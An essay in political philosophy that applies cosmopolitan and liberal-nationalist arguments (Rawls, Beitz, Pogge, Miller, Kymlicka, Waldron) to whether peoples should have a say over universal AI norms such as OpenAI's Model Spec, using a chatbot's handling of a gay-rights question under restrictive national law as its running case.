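# Cosmopolitan objections to giving peoples a say over universal AI norms

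## What it means for a people to have a say over AI norms

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, writes rules for what its chatbot will discuss, what it will refuse and how it handles contested subjects. Other developers do the same, and many of these rules apply in every country where people use the product. Some argue that nations, cultures and indigenous peoples should have a say in these rules as groups. Cosmopolitans disagree because they take each human being, regardless of nation, to be an equal and ultimate unit of moral concern. They argue that nobody chooses a birthplace, so birth into a group cannot by itself justify treating anyone differently, and that the makers of an AI model owe a justification of its rules to each person equally. Most of the arguments on both sides come from political philosophy, where the same dispute concerns wealth, borders and sovereignty.

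A people is a group that shares institutions, a culture or a history and claims the right to govern itself. It has a say over a norm when it has a recognized power to shape that norm, through a vote, a veto, a right to be consulted or its own version of the norm. A universal AI norm is a rule for a model's behaviour that holds wherever people use the model, while a group-specific AI norm holds only for members or residents of a given nation or culture.

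### Where a model's values come from

Values enter a model at several stages, starting with the training data. The developer trains the model to predict text across a huge collection of writing, and the model picks up habits of description from that writing without anyone writing a norm. A people could still influence the result by supplying its archives, attaching conditions to their use or withholding them, though a people with little written material would have little to bargain with. The journalist Reed Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that when OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to a country, it does not repeat this first training, because that would cost too much. It adds further training on top, which can, for example, improve the model's command of a dialect by making better use of samples already in the data. A people that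 gets involved only after the first training therefore works largely with what the original collection included.

The next stage is training on preferences. Raters, or another model that applies written criteria, compare possible answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. A people could have a say here by choosing the raters or writing their guidelines. Hiring raters in a country would not by itself give its people a say, since a rater in Nairobi who applies guidelines from San Francisco is following standards that others set.

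Some AI companies also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does this and gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules rank highest, and no developer or user can override them. System rules also come from OpenAI, but the company can vary them by product or by user characteristics such as age. Instructions from developers (here, the businesses and institutions that build services on the model) rank next, followed by instructions from users and then guidelines, which context alone can override. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

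According to OpenAI's essay *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), any OpenAI employee may propose changes to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text. The public can send feedback, which the company credits with many changes. This is consultation at most, and it gives peoples no standing as peoples. OpenAI also argues that somebody has to decide which trade-offs to make where not everyone agrees on an answer, because intelligence alone does not settle them, however clever models become. If peoples could vote on the text, they would still be voting only on how OpenAI intends its models to behave, since the company concedes that the models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

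The remaining stages come after the developer has finished its work. A deployer, such as a ministry or a university, can instruct the model how to behave within its own service, so a national institution can act quite directly at this stage. Users can then adjust the model through custom instructions and stored memories, which gives each person some control over their own conversations but gives a people no collective say, unless millions of separate choices count as a collective decision.

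How much a people's say matters depends on which rules it can change. An education ministry may have an OpenAI model teach in the national language and follow the national syllabus, but no ministry may have it assist persecution or mass surveillance, because OpenAI's red lines forbid both in every deployment.

Between those extremes, the rules give a state's law more influence than a culture's preferences, which can change little more than style. In ChatGPT itself, localization (adapting a global model to a country's language, law or culture) must not override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) adds that localization may affect language or tone but cannot change the substance or balance of the facts, and that ChatGPT will tell users when it has left something out for legal reasons. A government that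 builds its own service as an ordinary developer has more freedom, because OpenAI encourages such customers to follow the localization rule but does not require it, though its general usage policies still apply. These terms date from October 2025. OpenAI has revised the document since, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to localization in the August 2026 revision, though they mention some small changes without naming them.

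### Who decides, and who gets which answer

Talk of giving peoples a say usually mixes the question of who decides a norm (input) with the question of whether the norm treats people in different places differently (output). Answering the input question means finding the procedure that could have produced a different rule, and identifying who holds a vote, a veto or a right to consultation in it. The output question can be tested by sending the model the same request from two countries and comparing the replies.

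A group can be treated differently under AI norms without having a say over them. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, drawing on expert guidance and developmental science, but teenagers do not get a vote on those principles. Having a say also need not lead to different treatment, since delegates of all the world's peoples might meet, bargain and adopt a single rule that binds every user alike.

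A cosmopolitan might object to either half, the input or the output. Suppose that the delegates have one vote per people. Estonia has about 1.4 million inhabitants and India about 1.4 billion, so each Estonian would have roughly a thousand times the weight of each Indian (if India counts as one people, which is open to dispute). This objection to the input applies even if the resulting rule is excellent and identical everywhere. The objection to the output is that two individuals with the same question get different answers because they live on different sides of a border, and weighting votes by population would not change that.

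The output test can mislead. The norm "Comply with the law of the country where the user is" has the same wording everywhere, and by the definition above it is a universal AI norm, but it will produce different answers in Madrid and Abu Dhabi. A company that follows it could plausibly claim to treat all users alike, and the user who receives less would have good reason to be unconvinced. Assessing how a norm treats people requires looking at the answers they receive as well as at its wording.

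### Peoples, states and governments

A people is not the same as a state, which is a legal organization that claims sovereignty over a territory, or a government, which consists of the officials who run the state at a given time. The Sámi live across Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia and have no state of their own, while the United Kingdom is one state in which the Scots and the Welsh also claim to be peoples. A people also differs from the residents of a country. In the United Arab Emirates, foreign nationals far outnumber citizens, so a rule for everyone in the country mostly governs residents who are not part of the Emirati people.

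This matters because companies negotiate with governments. OpenAI reports that governments around the world have told it they want to build "sovereign AI" with the company. Albergotti's sources described a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government's use, and one said the country hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That would give the government a say, but to show that the people had one too, we would need some evidence that they had authorized the government to speak for them on the matter or could correct it if they disliked the result.

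Philosophers do not always distinguish peoples from states either. The usual reference point is the American philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of international justice starts from peoples. Pierik and Werner, in *Cosmopolitanism in context*, describe his starting point as "peoples, organized in sovereign states", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002) reports that his cosmopolitan critics object to privileging states over individuals. Treating the two as the same is understandable, since a people without a state has few ways to act abroad, but it risks confusing two questions about AI norms. An argument that a people should govern itself does not by itself show that its present rulers should edit a chatbot, and an argument against those rulers does not refute the people's own claim.

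### Three elements of any cosmopolitan view

Cosmopolitans disagree about institutions, duties and much else. Later writers most often start from the three-element definition that the philosopher Thomas Pogge gave in *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty* (1992).

The first is individualism, which holds that the ultimate units of concern are persons, not families, tribes, cultural or religious communities, nations or states. Pogge allows that groups may count, but "only indirectly", through their individual members. For AI norms, this means a people's wish to shape a model can carry weight, but only through what it does for particular human beings.

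The second, universality, gives this status to every living human equally. A resident who objects to her country's version of a chatbot counts as much as the minister who ordered it, and as much as a user on another continent.

The third element, generality, means that persons are ultimate units of concern for everyone, not only for their compatriots or fellow believers. Pogge's later chapter, *Cosmopolitanism*, states that cosmopolitan standards are meant to bind collective agents as well as individuals. On this view, a company in California could not say that the treatment of users in the Gulf is only the Gulf's concern.

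That chapter lists four commitments instead of three, adding impartiality, which economists call the anonymity condition. It requires that if a certain number of people suffer a certain fate, the assessment must be the same whoever they are. For example, a million users who receive a censored answer matter equally whether they are Estonians or Emiratis. Pierik and Werner think the other commitments already cover impartiality, and whether it is counted separately matters little to the present dispute.

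Pogge's elements define moral cosmopolitanism. They do not by themselves call for any authority above states, which institutional cosmopolitanism also demands. Mikalsen (2019) finds no necessary conflict between the elements and a legal order of sovereign states. Pogge himself treats the choice between a world state and a system of separate states as partly an empirical question of which arrangement best serves the interests of human beings, considered equally. He also expects that quite different societies could secure human rights through institutions that suit their own cultures.

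By the same reasoning, someone who accepts all three elements could favour either one AI model with one set of norms or many national versions, depending on which serves individual users better. Pierik and Werner report that some cosmopolitans give states only instrumental value, while more moderate ones accept that an association may have value of its own as long as principles of cosmopolitan justice limit what it may do. The moderates can give a people more say over AI norms, but neither group will let that say override what each person is owed.

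### A question about gay rights

Suppose a country's law forbids promoting same-sex relationships, and a resident asks a chatbot about gay rights. This case is close to real plans for national versions of chatbots. Albergotti reported that in a country with such a law, ChatGPT might one day tell the user that the request breaks the law.

The developer could answer as it would anywhere else, refuse and cite the law, or leave out part of the answer and say so. It could also slant the answer towards the state's view without telling the user, which OpenAI's published policy for ChatGPT prohibits.

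The law forbids promotion, but the resident has only asked a question, so somebody has to decide whether a neutral account of marriage law in Spain counts as promotion. If the company's lawyers decide cautiously, the resident faces a stricter norm than the legislature passed, and the company has set part of it. The input question therefore has at least two answers here, the legislature and the company, and the resident may have had no vote in either. On the output side, a person who types the same words across the border gets the full reply.

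We don't yet know who the resident is. She may belong to an internal minority (the members of a group who reject its norms or suffer from them). She could just as easily support the law and want material for a school essay.

A cosmopolitan would ask whether anyone can justify the restriction to this resident, who counts as much as anyone else, when people elsewhere get a full answer to the same question. A liberal nationalist, who thinks liberal values themselves support protecting national cultures and national self-government, would ask whether the law protects a culture its members depend on and leaves them the liberties that make such a culture worth protecting. A Rawlsian would ask whether this society respects basic human rights and consults its members well enough that outsiders, including a foreign company, ought to tolerate its law.

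## 1971–1989: Nationality as morally arbitrary

The cosmopolitan argument from the luck of birth goes back to Rawls, who developed it for a single country, and to two younger philosophers who thought he had no good reason to limit it that way.

### Rawls on luck

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if none of them could rig the choice in their own favour. He imagined them choosing in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides each person's class, wealth, talents and idea of a good life. A man who knew he was rich might call welfare taxes unjust, and he would probably say the opposite if he knew he was poor. Behind the veil, he has to pick principles he could accept whether he is rich or poor. Rawls thought people would choose equal basic liberties first, and then the difference principle, which allows inequalities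 of wealth and authority only if they benefit the least advantaged.

The veil hides these facts because Rawls regarded them as luck. Michael Sandel's textbook *Justice* explains his reasoning by comparing society to a race. Feudal societies fix people's ranks at birth, whereas a free market lets everyone run. But children from supportive, educated families start well ahead, so the race is hardly fair. Rawls thought talent was undeserved too, and he wanted principles that set aside whatever seems "arbitrary from a moral point of view". He thought justice concerns how institutions deal with such luck, and did not consider the luck itself unjust.

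Nationality looks like an obvious addition to the list, and Rawls came close to adding it. In the book's opening chapter, *Justice as Fairness*, he remarked that everyone starts life in some particular position in "some particular society", and that this position affects their prospects. But he treated the society he was writing about as a closed system, isolated from all others. Although the people behind his veil don't know their class, they know they are choosing for one society.

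### Why Rawls stopped at the border

Part of the explanation is that Rawls wanted to solve the simplest case first and expected the remaining problems to be easier afterwards. He also warned that the law of nations might require different principles, reached in a somewhat different way. When he turned to relations between states, he imagined a second original position for their representatives, who agreed on familiar rules such as keeping treaties and staying out of each other's affairs, but not on a difference principle for the world.

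Another, deeper reason concerns which inequalities "arbitrary" was supposed to condemn. According to Feldman (2007), in *Cosmopolitan Law?*, Pogge held that Rawls treated justice as a property of institutions and assumed that the relevant institutions did not exist at the global level. Thomas Nagel read Rawls similarly. In a passage quoted by Mises Wire, a libertarian publication, Nagel argues that arbitrary inequalities become objectionable only between people who take part in the same coercively imposed legal and political order. On this reading, two Swedes can complain to each other about unequal starting points because Swedish law binds them both and produces the inequality, but a Swede and a Malian have no such law in common. Mises Wire objects that Nagel has not shown why people should set up such an order in the first place, which is a fair question, though it does not help anyone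 who wants to extend Rawls's principles to the whole world.

### Beitz and Pogge cross the border

In *International Distributive Justice*, part of his book *Political Theory and International Relations*, the American political theorist Charles Beitz (1979) began by granting Rawls's assumption that societies are self-sufficient. Even then, he argued, the representatives of states would notice that some countries have oil or good farmland and others have very little. He held that nobody deserves the natural resources their country happens to have. A representative who did not know what resources her own country had would therefore agree to redistribute resources, or the benefits from them, so that every society had a fair chance to build just institutions and meet its members' basic needs.

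Beitz then dropped the assumption of self-sufficiency. Once trade and investment tie societies together, he argued, the veil of ignorance must also hide citizenship, and the difference principle applies to the whole world. The parties behind this global veil are individuals, not states.

Beitz's argument for worldwide equality depended on economic interdependence as well as the luck of birth. He criticized the philosopher David Richards for applying Rawls's principles globally without noticing that they depend on social cooperation. For Beitz, the luck of birth explains why people who already share institutions should ignore nationality when they design them. He thought it could support claims without any cooperation only in the case of natural resources.

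Pogge put it more bluntly in *Realizing Rawls* (1989), calling nationality "just one further deep contingency", like race, gender, social class or genetic endowment. Feldman reports that Pogge was astonished by Rawls's acceptance of the familiar state-centred principles of international law and favoured a single hypothetical contract among all the world's individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*, many commentators agreed that Rawls had been inconsistent. If an unequal share of income is unjust when it results from being born to poor parents in Ohio, it is hard to see why it is acceptable when it results from being born in Mali.

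Feldman objects to this kind of global contract mainly because it fits badly with a world of powerful states and weak international agreements. He may well be right, but his objection is about feasibility and does not show that Rawls is consistent.

### The argument against group-specific AI norms

Beitz and Pogge were concerned with wealth, resources and institutions. Adapted to AI, the argument from luck would run roughly as follows:

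1. Nobody chooses the nation or culture they are born into.
2. A feature that a person did not choose cannot by itself justify giving that person less than others get.
3. A group-specific AI norm gives some users less than others get because of their nation or culture.
4. So nation or culture cannot by itself justify the norm, and its defenders owe those users a further reason.

The conclusion leaves open whether a further reason exists. Showing that all group-specific AI norms are unjust would therefore require a much stronger second premise, that an unchosen feature may never affect how people are treated.

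The British political philosopher David Miller has attacked the stronger premise for two decades. In *Against Global Egalitarianism* (Miller 2005), he distinguishes two senses of "morally arbitrary". It can mean that a person is not responsible for having some feature, or that the feature is irrelevant and ought not to affect how anyone treats her. Nationality is usually arbitrary in the first sense. Miller argues that cosmopolitans conclude it is irrelevant only by switching from the first sense to the second.

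To connect the two, they would need a principle that it is wrong to treat people differently if they differ only in ways they are not responsible for. Miller thinks this is plainly false. People disabled from birth are not responsible for their disability, yet almost everyone thinks they should get extra resources because of it. AI offers an even simpler counterexample. Nobody chooses their mother tongue, but having a model answer one user in Estonian and another in Hindi wrongs neither.

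Nils Holtug (2011) criticised Miller's objection in *The cosmopolitan strikes back*. By Miller's account, Holtug replied that the disability case is no problem for luck egalitarians, who think it unjust for people to be worse off through bad luck. Extra help for a disabled person makes up for bad luck, whereas a worse answer for someone born in the wrong country would add to it. In his rejoinder, which appears online as *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, Miller accepts the point about disability and switches to eye colour. An actor does not choose to have blue eyes, but they are relevant if the script calls for a blue-eyed character, so we need to know what a decision is for before we can tell which features matter. Luck egalitarians have a principle that makes nationality irrelevant, but cosmopolitans had presented the argument as one that should persuade people who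 are not luck egalitarians.

I'd put the damage this way in plain terms: Miller defeats the strong premise and leaves the weak one standing.

 

The weak premise is still useful because it shows that a government or company has not yet given a reason for a norm if its whole case is that people in a particular place do things that way. Miller himself takes seriously the idea that equality is the default, so that anyone who favours unequal treatment has to defend it. He defends global inequality by appealing to national self-determination, which is the kind of further reason the argument requires.

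### Ties that nobody chose

Miller also thinks that unchosen ties can be reasons in themselves. When a child goes missing, he argues, it is equally bad whoever the child is, but her parents have an overwhelming reason to search for her, her neighbours have a weaker one, and a stranger may only have to tell the police what he knows. A child does not choose her parents, and nobody thinks this cancels what they owe her. Miller sees nationality as a weaker tie of the same general kind, in which people commit themselves to a group and expect its other members to reciprocate.

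Holtug doubts that the comparison works, since we never meet most of our compatriots. He adds that it would be obscene to ask two children in danger their nationalities before deciding which to rescue. Miller answers that it is not obscene to rescue one's own child first, so relationships can matter even in emergencies. He would say the same of a Swede who pulls a fellow Swede out of the water first, though many readers who accept the parent's choice will hesitate over the Swede's. Miller concedes that the two sides may be at an impasse where such judgments conflict.

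Other critics accept that national ties matter morally but dispute how much they can justify. Pogge (1996), in *The bounds of nationalism*, argues that priority for compatriots is limited in scope and does not justify existing international inequalities. *Global justice, national responsibility and transnational power* (2011) accepts that national membership can have value in itself under certain conditions, but adds that friendship and family can too, and that national membership need not be the most important of the three.

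Even if Miller is right about the tie between compatriots, that tie gives little support to a norm that withholds answers. Special ties normally give people reasons to do more for each other, but a user who is refused an answer gets less than a foreigner does. Parents do restrict what their children read, but the tie between adult compatriots is not like the tie between parent and child.

In Miller's example, the police should put equal effort into finding every missing child because they have no special relationship to any of them. An AI developer that serves users in many countries is in much the same position. A national broadcaster that builds a chatbot for its own public is more like the neighbours in the example, and could more plausibly cite a special relationship as a reason to put local needs first.

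### Can people choose a culture?

The first premise is true of birthplaces but less clearly true of cultures. Beitz drew a helpful contrast, though between natural resources and talents rather than birthplaces and cultures. A pianist did not deserve her gift, but she has chosen to develop it and it has become part of who she is, so interfering with it means interfering with her. The diamonds under someone's back yard have no such connection to the owner. Beitz concluded that the distribution of resources is a purer case of moral arbitrariness than the distribution of talents.

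Culture seems closer to the piano playing than to the diamonds. A woman may have been raised in a faith, but if she has practised it for thirty years, questioned it and dropped the parts she could not believe, it is no longer just something that happened to her. A defender of group-specific AI norms could say that such norms respond to commitments like hers and have nothing to do with the luck of birth.

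That would be a good reason to give this woman a model that respects her faith, but not to give the same model to her neighbour, who left the faith at nineteen. The pianist's claim to her talent protects her own playing and gives her no authority over what anyone else plays. A norm that depended on each person's endorsement would have to vary from person to person. It would then be customization, in which each user chooses changes to the model's behaviour.

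Staying in a culture does not prove that someone endorses it. She may lose her family, job or safety if she leaves, and she can hardly weigh the alternatives if she is not allowed to read about them.

### The gay-rights question, with two different norms

The third premise claims that a norm gives some people less, but that depends on the norm. The resident in the gay-rights example would get less if the chatbot refused to tell them which countries let same-sex couples marry but gave a woman across the border a full answer.

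Miller uses two villages to show how we compare opportunities. If one has a football pitch and the other has a tennis court, he sees no inequality that matters. If one has a school but no church and the other has a church but no school, most people would say that their opportunities are unequal, because neither makes up for the lack of the other. He argues that these judgments rely on standards from a shared culture, and that we often lack common standards when we compare societies. He allows that we can still compare them in extreme cases, where one set of opportunities is strictly smaller than another.

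A refusal looks like one of those exceptions. On this question, the resident gets everything the other woman gets except the answer, so nobody needs to settle how different cultures value information to see that she has less. Asking again will not help her. The argument from arbitrariness is strong here because the two women differ only in where they live.

Her government may say that it is protecting public morality, which would be a further reason that critics would have to answer on its merits. The company might say that the answer could get her into trouble with the police, but this seems a better reason to add a warning than to withhold the facts.

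Even in this strong case the argument is incomplete, because the company could treat both women equally by refusing them both. To show that the resident should get the answer, a cosmopolitan needs a separate premise, such as that people have a claim to accurate information about the law and their own lives. Moral arbitrariness only explains why such a claim would hold across borders.

Now suppose that the model gives both women the same facts about marriage and criminal law, but uses a more formal tone with the resident and illustrates its answer with a court case from her region. The other woman gets a chattier reply with a couple in Madrid as the example. The treatment differs, but as with the football pitch and the tennis court, it is hard to say who has less. Either woman could also ask for the other style. The third premise therefore fails, and the argument hardly applies.

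Tone can do real harm. If the model treats every mention of a same-sex couple as shameful, the resident learns what it was set up to convey about people like her, even if each fact is correct. Default examples in which every family has a mother and a father could do milder harm of the same kind. A useful check is whether a user of the other country's version would lose anything she could not recover with one more request.

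### An equal vote for each people

The argument as stated concerns the answers people get. To apply it to votes, we have to treat influence over a norm as something one person can have less of than another. Giving each people one vote then looks suspect, because an Indian would have far less influence than an Estonian only because they were born into a larger people.

Again, the argument only requires a further reason, and there is a plausible one. If votes were allocated by population, the largest peoples could outvote the small ones on everything, including how a model handles small languages. Someone behind a veil that hid her nationality might well want extra protection for small peoples on matters that mainly concern them, but she would have much less reason to give them a thousandfold advantage on a rule that applies to everyone.

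Beitz's treatment of states suggests how a cosmopolitan could accept such an arrangement. He thought states might be the right bodies to carry out global duties of justice because they are better placed than individuals to do so, although their duties derive from those of persons. Similarly, peoples could vote on AI norms as agents for their members, if that served the members well. The argument counts against an equal vote only when the vote's defenders claim that peoples are entitled to it in their own right. It has little force against consultation, since hearing one people's objections need not reduce anyone else's influence.

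### Internal minorities and emigrants

Nationality is a bad guide to the values of an internal minority, though defenders of group norms often assume it is a reasonable guide to what a user values. The resident who asks about marriage may be gay, and then a norm that supposedly reflects her people's values works against her. Giving her people an equal vote at a world assembly would not help, because her delegate would probably vote for the restriction.

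Beitz made a related point about poverty. He saw no reason to expect the world's worst-off group to coincide with the population of any state, so a global difference principle would also require changes inside states. Likewise, the people who lose most from a norm against discussing gay rights are a group within the country, and a comparison of whole peoples would miss them.

Miller's own theory gives this minority some protection. He defends national identity on the condition that it stays open to debate and revision, with adequate opportunities for all sections of the community to contribute. Gay citizens who cannot get an accurate account of how other countries treat gay people are in a poor position to contribute. A nationalist who accepts Miller's condition therefore has a reason to oppose the refusal without conceding that nationality is morally arbitrary.

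Dissenting minorities within a people give less support to the case for one universal AI norm, because universal norms have dissenters too. A devout user who dislikes how a model talks about sex by default may be in the minority among the company's users, even if most of her compatriots agree with her. A dissenter's complaint becomes serious when the norm deprives her of something important and she has no way around it; being outvoted is not an injustice in itself. This is a strong objection to withholding information, whether the rule is national or global, but a weak objection to a default tone that she can change. Surveys can measure how many people disagree with their compatriots, but a norm can wrong someone even if she is the only dissenter.

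Emigrants raise a more practical difficulty, because a developer has to identify a people's members somehow. A woman who left a Gulf state for Madrid at twenty might still write to her chatbot in Arabic. She gets the Spanish version of the norm if it follows location, but if it follows citizenship or language, she gets the version for the country she left, and she may have left because of its laws. The developer can't tell from any of these signals what she believes, and she might be more devout than her cousins at home.

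A norm based on location assigns a Spanish engineer in Abu Dhabi to a people he does not belong to. But he moved there as an adult and could presumably go home, so he cannot complain that the norm penalizes him for an accident of birth. An Emirati citizen who was born there and cannot easily leave has a stronger complaint, even though the norm is supposed to express her people's values.

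## 1989–2000: Cultural membership and self-determination in reply

After Beitz and Pogge, defenders of national self-government needed a reason for it that did not depend on where people happen to be born. Liberal philosophers offered two. Some, led by Will Kymlicka, argued that individuals need a culture in order to choose how to live (the culture argument). Others argued that people have an interest in jointly making the rules they live under (the authorship argument), which the political theorist Anna Stilz later developed most fully.

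The same nations tend to use both the culture argument and the authorship argument, so the two are easy to confuse. The culture argument mostly concerns the answers people get from AI, while the authorship argument concerns who decides the rules. Suppose a company in California builds a model that speaks flawless Estonian and knows Estonian law, poetry and politics, without consulting anyone in Estonia. That would largely answer the culture argument, but it would not weaken the authorship argument, because Estonians had no part in writing the model's rules.

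The arguments also differ in how much they can justify. A people might claim a model that works well in its language, but that hardly gives it a say, since a company can supply such a model without being asked. It might also claim a right to be consulted, a veto over a universal norm, or control over what the model tells its members.

### Culture as the context in which people choose

In *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989) and *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Kymlicka started from the liberal idea that people should be able to choose their own ends and revise them later. He argued that people need options to choose from, and that their culture both provides the options and gives them meaning (quoted in Ashcroft, *Liberalism, Culture, and Contextual Meaning*, 2014). A girl can hardly want to become a judge, a nun or a fiddler unless she has some idea of what those lives are like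 and why anyone would want them, and she learns this from the language and history around her.

By 1995 Kymlicka had in mind a particular kind of culture, which he called a societal culture. It covers most of life, from school and work to religion and recreation, and it usually has its own territory, language and institutions. Catalans would qualify, but atheists, gay people and the working class would not, however much the members of each group have in common.

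Kymlicka then defended cultures using the cosmopolitans' own premise, the luck of birth. He argued that nobody chooses to be born into a small or weakened culture, so its members suffer bad luck that a fair society should correct. He proposed special rights for such groups, including self-government and guaranteed representation. Ashcroft reads this as a demand for something like equally healthy cultures. The philosopher Alan Patten observes that liberals who care about equality disagree over whether treating people equally means ensuring the equal survival of their cultures.

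Adapted to AI, the culture argument would run roughly as follows:

1. To choose how to live, people need options that make sense to them.
2. Their language and institutions supply those options.
3. If schools, employers and public offices come to rely on models that work badly in a small language, its speakers will do more of their studying and working in a larger one, and their own culture will offer them less.
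4. Nobody chose to be born a speaker of the small language.
5. So its speakers have a claim to help that speakers of English do not need.

The third premise is a prediction that could turn out false. Cheap translation might let an Estonian student read engineering papers in Estonian that no publisher would have paid to translate. If the prediction holds, the argument strongly supports a competent model and moderately supports consulting the language's speakers, who know best which words the model gets wrong. It supports a veto only if a people can show that a particular universal norm damages its culture. A red line against helping to build nerve agents, for example, does not change Estonian culture.

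Control of content is the hardest to defend. Kymlicka defends protecting a minority from the larger society's decisions, but not letting a group restrict its own members' basic liberties. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* adds that people can fully evaluate their own values only if they can compare them with those of other cultures. The resident who asks a chatbot about gay rights may be making such a comparison. A refusal would deprive her of the ability to revise her ends, and that ability was Kymlicka's reason for caring about her culture.

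### Belonging and self-respect

A model could meet all of Kymlicka's demands, and generate perfect Romani, while still repeating old slanders about the Roma. Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, explain better than Kymlicka what would be wrong with that. They describe "encompassing groups", whose shared culture shapes many important parts of life and whose members recognize one another as members even though most never meet. People don't have to accomplish anything to belong to such a group. Being a good Irishman is an achievement, they remark, but being an Irishman is not. Because membership is secure and visible, it becomes part of people's sense of who they are, and contempt for the group hurts its members' self-respect.

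Margalit and Raz add that in matters of respect and dignity, people's own responses, justified or not, are up to a point the final reality. This makes the case for consultation firmer than Kymlicka's. Engineers can count a model's grammatical mistakes in Romani without consulting any Roma speakers, but they have to ask the Roma to learn what they find degrading. The same point does not justify giving peoples control, because a nation may also feel insulted by an accurate account of its crimes. Margalit and Raz think the case for protecting a group weakens or disappears if its culture depends on exploiting or persecuting people.

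Most of their article concerns a much greater power, a group's right to decide whether its territory should become an independent state. This right settles who decides, and the group's decision binds others even if it is a mistake. Its conditions limit its promise as a model for a say over AI. The group must form a substantial majority in the territory, since people are still most directly affected by what happens in their own region. A people without a majority anywhere has no right to make the decision. Others should consider its interests when they decide, which in the case of AI would mean consulting it.

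The group must also act for the right reasons, which are its prosperity and self-respect. Katanga, a province of the Congo, could not claim self-determination to keep its uranium to itself. Similarly, a government could not use this right to demand a chatbot that shields the ruling family from criticism. The new state must be likely to respect its inhabitants' basic rights and must take steps to avoid gravely damaging other countries.

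Margalit and Raz reject the idea that every part of a political unit holds a veto over belonging to it. Such a veto seems to rest on consent, but the consent would come only from groups, and nobody has said which groups count. They ask whether the group of people whose surnames begin with "g" and end with "e" should have one. Anyone who proposes that each people may veto a universal AI norm must answer the same question. The right to self-determination they defend allows a group to leave, but a merger also needs the other side's agreement. By analogy, a people could run its own model in its own institutions without gaining any power over the model that everyone else uses.

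They consider even the right to leave a second-best solution. They would much prefer that an impartial tribunal judge each case, and they let groups judge their own cases only because no international body can enforce such judgments. If a credible body heard peoples' complaints about AI models, this reason for letting each people decide alone would weaken.

### Public culture and trust

The Israeli philosopher Yael Tamir, in *Liberal Nationalism* (1993), separated national self-determination from self-rule. She understood national self-determination as an individual's claim to live publicly as a member of their nation, where its culture is visible. That requires public space and institutions but not necessarily a state. Her view would support an AI public service assistant in Cardiff that works in Welsh and can answer questions about Welsh institutions, but it gives the Welsh government no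 reason to control what a chatbot tells people in Welsh at home.

Miller's argument in *On Nationality* (1995) relied more on trust. Democracy requires people to accept losing a vote, pay for strangers' pensions and listen to opponents, and Miller thought they do so more readily when they share a national identity. Liberal theorists had mostly assumed this national setting without defending it. Kymlicka and Straehle (1999), in *Cosmopolitanism, Nation-States, and Minority Nationalism*, observed that theorists of economic justice study national economies and constitutional theorists study national constitutions.

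Trust could matter for AI if voters learn about public affairs mainly through models. A Danish voter who asks a model about pension reform and gets an answer full of American assumptions will argue about American problems, and so will her neighbours. This gives Danes a reason to want a model that knows Danish politics, and gives their parliament some standing to tell developers what their models get wrong. But the same argument counts against a government that wants to remove its critics from the answers, because citizens cannot deliberate together about facts their government has hidden. How far shared identity produces trust is also an empirical question, and a diverse country may get its trust from courts and welfare offices that work.

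Some nationalists go further and value the relationship between compatriots for its own sake. Maguire (2024), in *Self-Determination and the Value of Nationality*, argues that respect for this relationship gives compatriots a claim to autonomy, and therefore a presumptive claim against interference in their collective affairs. Because the claim is presumptive, an outsider with a good enough reason may still interfere. A company would be interfering in Danish affairs if it refused to let Danish schools alter its civics tutor, but it hardly seems to interfere when it gives a Dane who asks a question at home the same answer as everyone else.

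### Waldron's patchwork life

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thought Kymlicka had misdescribed how people live. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), he described someone much like himself, who had moved from the south-western Pacific to California via Oxford and Edinburgh. This person eats Chinese food, follows Israeli politics and listens to a Maori soprano singing Verdi, without feeling that any of it makes his identity less clear. Waldron also warned that communities philosophers describe as cosy often hold ancient hatreds of their neighbours.

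Waldron agreed with Kymlicka that options get their meaning from culture, but denied that all of a person's options must get it from the same culture. A parent can read the Grimms' fairy tales to her child without being German. People therefore need access to many stories and roles rather than secure membership in one culture. If enough people manage to live with a mix of cultures, then not everyone needs a single culture, and nobody has a right to have theirs preserved on that ground. Applied to AI, Waldron's view favours one model that draws on as many traditions as possible, and user settings now let each person do some of the mixing.

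Kymlicka answered in *Multicultural Citizenship* that Waldron's cosmopolitan still lived within his own societal culture and was only enjoying what the varied English-speaking society of the United States offered. On this account, the opera and the Chinese restaurant belong to American culture, and the man depends on that culture as much as a monolingual farmer depends on his.

In *What is Cosmopolitan?* (2000), Waldron conceded part of this. He wrote that he had been wrong to suggest that people immersed in a particular culture cannot be cosmopolitan, since many cultures already contain a good deal of the world. Someone who never leaves Manhattan hears several languages on the way to work. But Waldron saw these as many fragments that happen to be available in one place, not as "New York culture" in any sense that matters to the argument. He had already argued in 1992 that counting cultures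 becomes trivial if availability is enough to make something part of one's culture.

Kymlicka has the stronger argument on language and institutions. The parent who reads the Grimms to her child presumably reads them in English, and she probably works in English too. Mixing cultures requires a medium, and Waldron's cosmopolitan was lucky to be born into one that carries almost everything. An Estonian who wanted to live like him while speaking only Estonian would need a model that could explain Verdi and Buddhism in Estonian. But Waldron is right that a medium can carry almost any content. Needing a medium is no reason to keep foreign content out, and if he describes ordinary cultures accurately, keeping it out would damage them.

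### Reasons instead of identities

Waldron's 2000 essay also argued that norms come with reasons, which their followers usually take to be true. In his example, an elder explaining why the group practises monogamy might talk about equality between lovers, or say that there is only one sun and one moon. He would not normally say that monogamy is what the group does. Most of us would likewise find it odd if a man said he tells his wife the truth because people around here do that. Outsiders can therefore try to understand and assess a group's reasons, which bears directly on any meeting about AI norms.

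A delegate who tells a developer only that "our people value this" has left out why they value it. Many Aboriginal communities in Australia, for example, avoid the names and images of people who have recently died. People who don't share this custom can still understand that a picture can cause grieving relatives pain. Once the delegate explains this, other peoples might accept a norm requiring any model to warn users before showing such images. The group's reason would then support a universal norm without the group needing a veto.

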